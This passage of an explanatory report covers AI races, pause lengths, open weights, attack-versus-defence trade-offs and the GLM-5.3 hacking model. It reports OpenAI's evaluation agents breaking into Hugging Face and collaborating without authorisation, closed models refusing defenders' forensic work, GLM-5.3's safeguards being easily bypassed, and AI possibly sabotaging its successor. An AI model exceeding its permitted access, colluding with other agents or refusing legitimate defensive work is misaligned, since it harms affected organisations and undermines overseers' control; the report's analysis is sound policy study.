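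The model leaves out any safety work that shared code makes possible. It also assumes that each added unit of safety slows development by the same amount. Some precautions barely slow development, and a product that customers trust may sell better.

### When luck decides the race

The most capable team in the 2013 model is certain to win if it takes the same precautions as everyone else. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They consider two countries. If one country's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

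1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 2, the leader has a 55% chance of winning, hardly better than a coin toss. With a decisiveness of 20, its chance is 88%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, close rivals gain so little by cutting corners that they mostly keep their precautions, and public information mainly lets countries that are far apart in the race compete less hard.

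Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it was building, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The United States responded with a rapid missile programme. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate public figures might have prevented some of this buildup. In the case of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, public information sped up the race instead. Its launch in October 1957 showed everyone that the two countries were close, and the US government quickly gave priority to a satellite project that had suffered repeated delays. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not test the model on a full set of races.

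It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers know what their effort will achieve. Much recent AI progress has come from larger and better-trained versions of a known design, which suggests that publishing capabilities could be risky. If powerful AI requires a new idea, luck will matter more and publication will be safer.

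Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. These races are more dangerous regardless of what the countries know about each other, because each country gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI fits this case if followers run powerful systems while the leader is still working.

A wider gap between leader and follower isn't always safer, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when countries use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. In those cases, helping it catch up would be dangerous, as Bostrom fears. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work by Stafford and others, a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are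 very hostile. Bostrom's argument is therefore weaker for bitter enemies than for ordinary competitors.

### How long could a leader stop?

Unlike these models, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the length of a pause in months. It models two countries, a leader and a follower, and measures capability on a scale from 0, when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

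The follower moves forward in two ways. It does its own research, which speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models. It also learns from the leader. This diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, which Gan calls *δ*:

follower's monthly progress = own research + *δ* × gap

In Gan's scenario, *δ* is about 0.106 and the follower starts 0.0585 behind, a lag of six months. In the first month, the follower gains about 0.0062 from the leader and 0.0014 from its own research, so about 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion.

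A follower can take much longer to catch up than its lag suggests. If the leader now stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it. Once the gap has halved, diffusion adds only half as much each month, and near the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind.

However, Gan assumed this difference rather than discovering it. Both figures are based on *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. The group judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan took six months and 12 months as inputs, then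 calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent.

The 81% figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. In a simpler version of the model with a constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up time implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion if the follower is four months behind, but only 58% if it is eight months behind. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and nobody has measured the diffusion share directly.

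### What a change in openness would do

Openness partly determines *δ*. If the leader published its methods, the follower could close more of the gap each month. But a follower can also learn by distilling products on sale, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its files, so even complete secrecy would not reduce *δ* to zero.

A simplified version of Gan's model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the follower's own research speeds up only because its computing power grows, and not because its models improve. The catch-up time after the leader stops is then

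ln(1 + *G*(*γ* + *δ*)/*a*) / (*γ* + *δ*)

where *G* is the gap, *γ* is the monthly growth rate of the follower's research capacity, and ln is the natural logarithm. The remaining term, *a*, is the monthly progress that the follower's own research would make at the start if its AI were already at capability 0. In Gan's scenario, *G* is 0.0585, *γ* is 0.0578 and *a* is 0.00162. (The follower's actual starting figure is lower, about 0.0014, because its AI begins slightly below 0 and is less help with research.) The results below are arithmetic with this simplified formula, not figures from Gan's paper.

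| Share of the gap closed by diffusion each month (*δ*) | Time until the follower catches up | Share of the lead left after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no diffusion) | 19.5 months | 80% |
| 0.053 (half of Gan's value) | 14.5 months | 56% |
| 0.106 (Gan's value) | 11.8 months | 38% |
| 0.213 (twice Gan's value) | 8.8 months | 16% |

The simplification does little harm here, since Gan's full model gives 12 months for the original value and 14.9 months for half of it.

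In this example, openness shortens the leader's possible pause but doesn't eliminate it. The leader could complete Bostrom's six months of safety work in every row. With twice as much diffusion, though, it would restart with less than a sixth of its lead and probably couldn't stop again if it found another problem. If the safety work took a year, the leader would have time for it only in the first two rows.

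Followers can also share research with each other. The model has only one follower, but we can treat a group that pools its research as a single follower with a higher *a*. If pooling doubled the group's own research, the catch-up time at Gan's value of *δ* would fall from 11.8 months to 8.4. A leader could therefore lose several months of possible delay even if it published nothing.

The table uses the same starting gap in every row, which probably understates the effect of secrecy, because a follower that had learned less from the leader in earlier years would now be further behind.

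Among followers with the same lag, however, those that rely more on diffusion from the leader take longer to catch up when it stops. Gan considers followers that are all six months behind and keeping pace with the leader. One that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch up, and one that gets 41% needs 7.6 months. One that does all its own research needs only six, because it doesn't slow down when the leader stops.

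A leader therefore can't work out how long it could wait by using a measured lag of a few months alone. It would also need to know how much of the follower's progress comes from distillation and other borrowing, which the lag doesn't measure.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader could also continue at a reduced speed. In a version of Gan's model where both sides work at a constant pace, the gap moves towards

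(*ν* − *a*)/*δ*

where *ν* is the leader's speed. As long as the leader moves faster than the follower's own research, it stays ahead. If openness doubles *δ*, the lead that it can hold at a given speed is halved. But diffusion alone can never take the follower past the leader, because it has nothing left to learn once they are level.

In the full scenario, the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. The leader could cut the share of its computing power it uses for capability research from 50% to about 0.9% and still finish first. But if it cut that far, it would have almost no lead left by the end, so it couldn't stop to deal with a new danger.

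Staying ahead also doesn't make the follower safe. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The model builds on an assumption by AI Futures Project that a single full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the risk falls to 29%. With half as much diffusion, the leader could pause for longer and lower it to 18%. But these figures assume that the danger ends for both countries once one of them finishes its takeoff. If the follower continues its own takeoff afterwards, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

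In a parallel to Bostrom's point about weaker but safer systems, AI Futures Project suggests that governments could forbid companies from using their newest models for AI research, perhaps allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would deliberately slow the research, partly to delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the development of its successor. In Gan's test of such a rule, it reduces the risk from 75% to 68% if there is no foreign rival. With a follower racing at full speed, it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when both countries' systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

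### Openness as a way to slow down together

A leader has more time if its rivals also stop. Openness may help with this, because countries can keep an agreement to pause only if they can check on each other. AI Futures Project recommends that an international agreement make all AI research public. That would let each side see the other's work and would discourage secret work on stronger systems. The group thinks publishing all research would be less attractive if the United States did it alone.

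Gan shows why monitoring becomes more important the longer a joint pause lasts. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. In the scenario, the leader has 12 months to react at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and eventually its burden outweighs the agreement's value to them.

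With Gan's invented costs and benefits, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until about month 19, or until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Public research could lower the cost of monitoring, but it would also give a cheating country more of the leader's ideas to use, which would shorten the time to react. Gan doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

In a related proposal from AI Futures Project, a government could require each company to spend a share of its computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. Regulators often can't tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. Publication would partly solve this, because a company that used the reserved computing power to improve its products would do all the work and give its competitors the same benefit. Openness would then remove a reason to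 race. The group acknowledges that companies might avoid using their best methods in the published experiments, which would make the safety work less useful.

### What do the leading companies say?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI work during 2026. A pause of a few weeks is a weak test of Bostrom's argument, because a company several months ahead of its rivals loses little from it. It is harder to say what would limit a pause of six months or a year.

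A common objection to slowing down is that if a government restrains its own industry, it may lose its lead to a foreign programme. Gan describes this objection, citing a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among other sources. Many AI company employees also want restraint to be collective. According to AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

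OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should decide how fast AI advances, rather than any single laboratory, company or interest group. The argument is about who has the right to slow AI down, and it would apply even if OpenAI had no close rivals.

The objection about foreign competition applies whether or not the rival publishes its models, since a closed Chinese model would threaten an American lead as much as an equally capable open one. Open release matters more indirectly, by helping other followers and making it harder to get everyone to stop.

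AI Futures Project estimates that, despite foreign competition, the United States could slow down for up to about a year and speed up again if China came close. It also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If China could steal each new system soon after it was finished, racing ahead would add little to the American lead. Developing more slowly with much better security might leave the United States further ahead when the most dangerous systems arrived. For a leader this vulnerable to theft, its decision to publish research may affect its lead less than its ability to keep anything secret.

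## When powerful AI spreads, who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Even if a developer kept a powerful AI model's weights secret, some attackers could steal them or use a competitor's model. Hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers usually couldn't get such a model. An open release would give them access, but it would also give access to attackers who had no other way to get one. Which side gains more depends on who would have had such a model anyway, and on whether it helps more with attack or with defence.

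### The case for spreading it

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent an extreme concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk giving a similar reason for founding OpenAI, that the best defence against the misuse of AI is to give it to as many people as possible.

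In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Cascio similarly argues that the knowledge behind an attack also helps people defend against it.

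Open models also let outsiders look for faults without the developer's permission. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, accepts that everyone can see the weaknesses of an open model, but adds that people can then fix them. AI models are harder to inspect than ordinary software, though, because their weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code. Dario Amodei doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thinks it "at least as likely" that they make them harder to develop.

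### What a developer can't take back

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts. It could do this because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic oversees, where automated systems screen users' requests. A developer that has released a model's weights can't see what people ask the model and has no accounts to ban.

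Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trains into an open model. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. Most people who download them probably mean no harm, but one careless or hostile person may be enough to cause it.

Suppose *n* actors have a dangerous technology, and each independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster with it in a given year. The chance that all of them avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is

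1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Number of actors (*n*) | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The right value of *n* depends on the disaster. Perhaps a few dozen chip owners could use an open model to start a takeoff of their own, but many thousands of people could afford to use one for hacking.

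The table also shows how much wider access would have to improve defences to offset the added risk. If it increased the number of actors from 10 to 1,000, and each of the original 10 had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, better defences would have to cut each actor's chance to about 0.01% to keep the total risk the same. A hundredfold reduction isn't absurd in computer security, where one fix can stop every attacker who relied on the same flaw. It would be much harder against a weapon that has no good defence.

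Real actors are not fully independent. If a thousand companies run the same model and it has a hidden fault, they may all be safe or all fail together. The chance of any disaster is then lower than the formula suggests, but a disaster could be a thousand times as large. The formula also ignores harm a monopolist might do on purpose, so a single actor looks safest in the table even if that actor is a dictator.

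### Would a single authority be safer?

Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can solve global coordination problems. He thinks the world may be safer with a singleton if attack turns out to take far fewer resources than defence.

He imagines that advances in biotechnology make it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains far too expensive. In a world with many independent powers, he expects it to get out eventually, either by accident or because someone releases it in a war, in a blackmail attempt, or out of a wish to end the world. He says attackers might also have the advantage in cyberwarfare, drones and molecular nanotechnology, but he doesn't claim that they will in any of these.

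Openness would make a ban on advanced AI harder to agree on and enforce, because more actors would have the technology. Bostrom separates two other effects of openness, which are to reduce the chance that a small group will control the future and to reduce the chance of a singleton. Someone could welcome the first effect and regret the second, because a singleton might be an authority that answers to everybody.

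Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for a tyranny, which could be worse than any in history. Its opponents could not flee abroad, no foreign army could defeat it, and advanced AI might let it detect every conspiracy. By contrast, a world with many powers can recover if one of them has a bad government.

Whether a singleton is safer than many independent powers depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that a singleton has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as a disaster in the table. The alternative is a hundred independent powers for ten years, which adds up to a thousand actor-years of risk. Those powers have a 63% chance of disaster if *p* is 0.1% a year, which makes the singleton safer, but a 9.5% chance if *p* is 0.01%, which makes the singleton more dangerous.

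### Would many AIs restrain one another?

Altman hopes that many AIs would keep an occasional bad one in check, which would avoid this choice. Bostrom finds that argument "quite problematic". Several AIs of similar strength would protect people only if most of them remained under human control. Competition among the AIs would not be enough by itself, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them.

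Openness could also make the AIs too similar. If laboratories build on the same published code, their systems may share a flaw, and the AIs meant to contain a failure could fail in the same way. Separate systems can also cause unintended trouble when they interact. Bostrom cites the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to each other.

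Bostrom describes conditions under which Altman's idea might work. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI or group of AIs would be strong enough to seize control, and the AIs would compete for human customers as companies do. But companies compete peacefully partly because a state enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to enforce it on AIs, Bostrom suggests, people might resemble the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which could only hope to ally themselves with the winning side.

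### Whom does withholding delay?

Bostrom was considering AI far beyond what exists today. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) addresses a more immediate decision, whether a laboratory should release the weights of a finished model that could help both attackers and defenders. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to something similar. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital probably can't do any of these.

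Commey's model gives each group a rate at which it finds an adequate substitute while the original is withheld. Skilled attackers have the rate *λS* and defenders have the rate *λD*. The average wait is 1/*λ*, so a rate of 0.5 a year means a wait of two years. Withholding gives skilled attackers an advantage in access over defenders if

*λS* > *λD*

This holds on average, and defenders may still be first in a particular case.

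After *t* years, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). An open release helps only if the group would not yet have found one, which has probability *e*^(−*λt*). With Commey's starting rates, 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the results after one year would be as follows.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Chance that release made the difference |
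|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

Here, release helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but it gives the most help to the opportunists in the last row, who attack only when it takes little money or effort. That is one reason Commey does not conclude that laboratories should release their models. A model might also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of his examples, skilled attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, so release still helps the attackers slightly more. He also counts it as a disadvantage of release that nobody can recall the weights.

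Withholding a model does not reduce the capability of a hostile state that already has an equivalent one, and it may deprive defenders of a tool. It could still be right if it prevented enough harm by others.

### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms. He tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions to see how much the result depends on them.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | When it tends to do best | Share of combinations in which it does best |
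|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | Opportunistic misuse is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then releases the weights with safeguards | Opportunistic misuse is high, but broad access also helps defenders a lot | 31% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Releases the weights at once, with safeguards that users can remove | Opportunistic misuse is moderate | 44% |
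| Minimally restricted open weights | Releases the weights at once with few safeguards | Opportunistic misuse is very low | 7% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions Commey tested, not the chances that each policy is right. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access did best in 32% of combinations and safeguarded open weights in 33%. With a narrower range, controlled access did best in only 8%. The results depended at least as much on the benefits he assigned to wide access, and on the chance that a closed provider would be hacked or captured by political interests, as on how fast attackers could find substitutes.

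Removable safeguards do well because Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model only 13% less useful to defenders. Skilled attackers remove them in every case. If safeguards deter less opportunistic misuse than this, the case for immediate release is weaker.

### Can defenders finish in time?

A defender-first window helps if the selected defenders finish protecting their systems before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance that they succeed is

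*μ*/(*μ* + *λS*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λS*)*τ*))

where *τ* is the length of the window in years and *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place. His starting value for *μ* is 2.5, an average of about five months. A one-year window then succeeds 70% of the time. A window that never closed would succeed only 72% of the time, because skilled attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

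A long window before public release can be of little use. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, and lengthening it barely raises that chance. Commey therefore recommends tying the release to finished work, such as tested fixes, instead of a date.

Z.ai tried a short window with GLM-5.3. It gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline. With Commey's starting rates, an 11-day window would succeed about 7% of the time. To have an even chance, defenders would have to finish in about two weeks on average.

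Anthropic had given defenders longer. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks without human help, to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The head start ended between four and five months later, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. At Commey's starting rates, defenders would have about a 50% chance of finishing in that time, but the rates are illustrative and Anthropic's defenders may have been faster or slower.

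Some defenders were fast. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it got access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

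Few projects have Mozilla's staff or its automatic updates. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, Chinese security teams working with Z.ai found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 findings were public when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects, some of which probably rely on a few volunteers. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn argues that AI can now find and repair flaws quickly, and that the hard part is getting the repairs onto people's machines.

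### How dangerous is GLM-5.3?

Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. In one test of building complete attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is small enough to be chance, so on this test a model that anyone could download performed about as well as one that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

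GLM-5.3 was still well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore had better tools than anyone relying on GLM-5.3. Most defenders don't have that access, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it has vetted.

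Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. This suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards stop few people who try to get past them, though it doesn't measure how many people they discourage from trying, which is what Commey's 62% refers to. A security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model.

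None of this measures actual damage. Anthropic ran its tests on isolated systems, and a forum discussion isn't an attack. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders.

### When a security fix helps the attacker

Epoch AI tested a situation in which defenders had already written the fix for a flaw. Programmers often publish a fix in a program's public code before the update reaches users, so attackers can learn of the flaw while most people's computers still have it.

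In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six successive Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Mozilla closed the main weakness on 27 October, after Epoch AI told it about the problem.

An attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed even though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on it. Two programs that do the same job can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist the same model. A stronger model might still succeed against Chrome.

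Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Epoch AI's result matters because a group with a few thousand dollars can now do the same work without a rare human expert or permission from a company that might close its account.

Faster attacks weaken one of the defenders' main advantages in software, which is that they can repair millions of machines quickly and cheaply. A two-week delay in delivering a fix was fairly safe when attackers needed a month to develop an attack from it, but it isn't if they need two days. Developers who delivered every fix within hours would leave attackers little time, even if the attackers had the same AI.

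### Hugging Face's defence

The best-known case of an open model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in an internal security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

Commey says Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models, which refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. CBS News names Claude Opus and Claude Fable among the models that refused, but Commey says Hugging Face did not identify the providers.

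The case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders responding to a break-in, but not how often this happens or how much longer the work would have taken without GLM-5.2. The open model also helped only after the break-in. Commey suggests that providers could offer emergency access to identified responders, or that organisations could keep a vetted model on their own computers without anyone publishing its weights. Hugging Face recommended that closed models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a fallback.

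The attacker in this case was mainly an unreleased model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Keeping the model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation also found that its agents had collaborated without authorisation. This only weakly supports Bostrom's doubt that many AIs would hold each other back, because the agents all belonged to one company and were working on the same evaluation, whereas Altman had in mind AIs with different owners.

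### Who profits from each answer?

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a cheap and capable open model threatens its business as well as computer security. Its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". jyn acknowledges Anthropic's financial motive but thinks the company is right about GLM-5.3.

Supporters of open weights have commercial motives too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models, which would help Nvidia sell chips. Companies that use AI want lower prices. According to Cybernews, the European bank Revolut said its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. Z.ai gains customers and attention by letting others download its model.

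Commey explains why neither closed providers nor open developers are likely to choose what is best for society. A closed provider keeps the revenue from restricting access but doesn't bear the harm to defenders who go without. An open developer may gain users or weaken a competitor, while the victims of misuse bear much of the harm. These incentives are a reason to want tests by people who sell neither kind of model. Epoch AI's Firefox study comes closer to that independence than Anthropic's report does, and both reach the same main conclusion, that GLM-5.3 can build serious attacks.

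### From computers to biology and nanotechnology

Some lessons from GLM-5.3 would apply to a model that was dangerous in another field. Users can remove any open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall its weights. An ability that one company restricts can also appear in a public model within months.

The balance between attack and defence doesn't carry over easily. Commey describes how drones in Ukraine at first helped a smaller army against a larger one. Once both sides had them, cheap attacks began to force expensive countermeasures. Drones are easier to restrict than software because someone has to build and maintain each one, but the same is true of the defences.

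Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as an AI's advice, so far fewer people could be capable of it than of misusing a hacking tool. But defence is also much slower than in software, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people in clinics. If defenders needed two years on average to deploy a vaccine and skilled attackers needed a year to find a substitute for a withheld model, Commey's formula would give a six-month defender-first window an 18% chance of success. The Firefox results are little help in estimating either of those times.

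There is even less evidence on whether molecular manufacturing would favor attackers or defenders, because nobody has built a nanofactory. The most relevant evidence from hacking is about skill, because the safeguards Bruns proposed for molecular machines work only against people who lack expert engineering ability. GLM-5.3 already gives anyone who can afford to run it some of the abilities of an expert hacker. An open model as skilled in molecular engineering would weaken those safeguards, although its users would still need a working machine.

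## Can development be open at first, or in part, and closed later?

Sharing AI research brings many of its benefits now, while the worst dangers would come later, when systems are powerful enough to start a takeoff. Bostrom therefore considers a project that starts open and closes near the end of development. If the final stage is still far off, competitors would probably learn today's discoveries by then anyway, so publishing them now would do little to narrow the gap between competitors.

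How much a leader gives up by publishing an idea depends on how far away the final stage is. As a rough calculation, suppose a secret idea takes two years on average to reach competitors and is equally likely to leak in any month. If the final stage is ten years away, the chance that the idea would still be secret by then is *e*^(−10/2), or 0.7%, so the leader gives up almost nothing by publishing it. If the final stage is two years away, the chance is 37%, and if it is six months away, 78%. The two-year average is invented, and the calculation ignores the extra time that publication gives competitors to improve the idea.

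The developer must also recognise the final stage in time to close development, which would be hardest before a fast takeoff. A sudden halt in publication can alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

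In a note, Bostrom adds that it may be easier to open a closed project than to close an open one. A company can publish a secret paper later, but it can't make people forget one they have read. If Bostrom is right, starting closed leaves more freedom to change course.

### A promise that the developer can withdraw

Bostrom's main objection to his own proposal is that it defeats one of the purposes of openness. People favour openness partly because they hope it will stop a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI to itself. A developer that can close its work when the technology becomes valuable has not credibly promised to share it.

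The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how such doubts could raise the risk of disaster. In the model, the leader's safety level can be as high as its lead divided by its rival's enmity, which measures how much the rival would mind losing. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a firm promise to share cut enmity to 0.25, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

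Now suppose the rival thinks the leader is as likely to break the promise as to keep it. Its enmity is then the average of 1 and 0.25, or 0.625. The leader can choose only 0.32, and the chance of disaster is 68%. In this invented example, a half-believed promise brings only a fifth of the benefit of a fully believed one.

Once a company has published a model under a permissive licence, people can keep using that model whatever the company does next, but the licence doesn't oblige the company to publish another. Besides openness, Bostrom suggests other ways to give rivals a stake in each other's success, including joint research ventures, shares in each other's companies and formal pledges to collaborate. A neutral third party, he adds, could monitor progress and help settle disputes. Shares are probably more convincing than a habit of publishing, because a company can't cancel shares that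 its rival owns.

### OpenAI's plan to become less open

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that it would share its work, but its founders discussed becoming less open almost from the start. According to correspondence on the website Internal Tech Emails, Demis Hassabis, who ran its rival DeepMind, sent Elon Musk the Slate Star Codex essay about a careless developer and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever gave his view of the essay on 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

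Willison (2024) quotes the central passage of Sutskever's email. Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast one, in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If OpenAI published everything, he wrote, somebody unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could easily build the unsafe kind, so it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company did not have to share the science. He still wanted to share everything in the short term, because it would help OpenAI recruit researchers.

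Musk replied "Yup", and OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, after he had sued the company. Until then, outsiders could easily have taken OpenAI's openness for a lasting principle, although two of its founders had privately agreed that it would not last. The openness was real, but it was poor evidence of what OpenAI would do with a more powerful system, which is the weakness Bostrom describes.

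OpenAI also had a commercial reason to close its models later, so the email doesn't prove that safety was why it did. OpenAI writes that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. As a non-profit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. A company that needs to attract that much investment has reason to keep its best work private. Either motive could have led OpenAI to close its models, so its behaviour can't show which mattered more.

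In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. The larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, and could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI had postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns. Before publishing, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for dangerous work in biology and hacking, to test how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and judged that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

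Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. OpenAI had given away models that its own products had already overtaken, and it kept the training data and code, so it had not returned to its 2015 policy. It still sells its best models as a service. GPT-6.2 Astra, available since 17 November 2026, can be used only through OpenAI's own products and API, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*.

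### Meta's change of course

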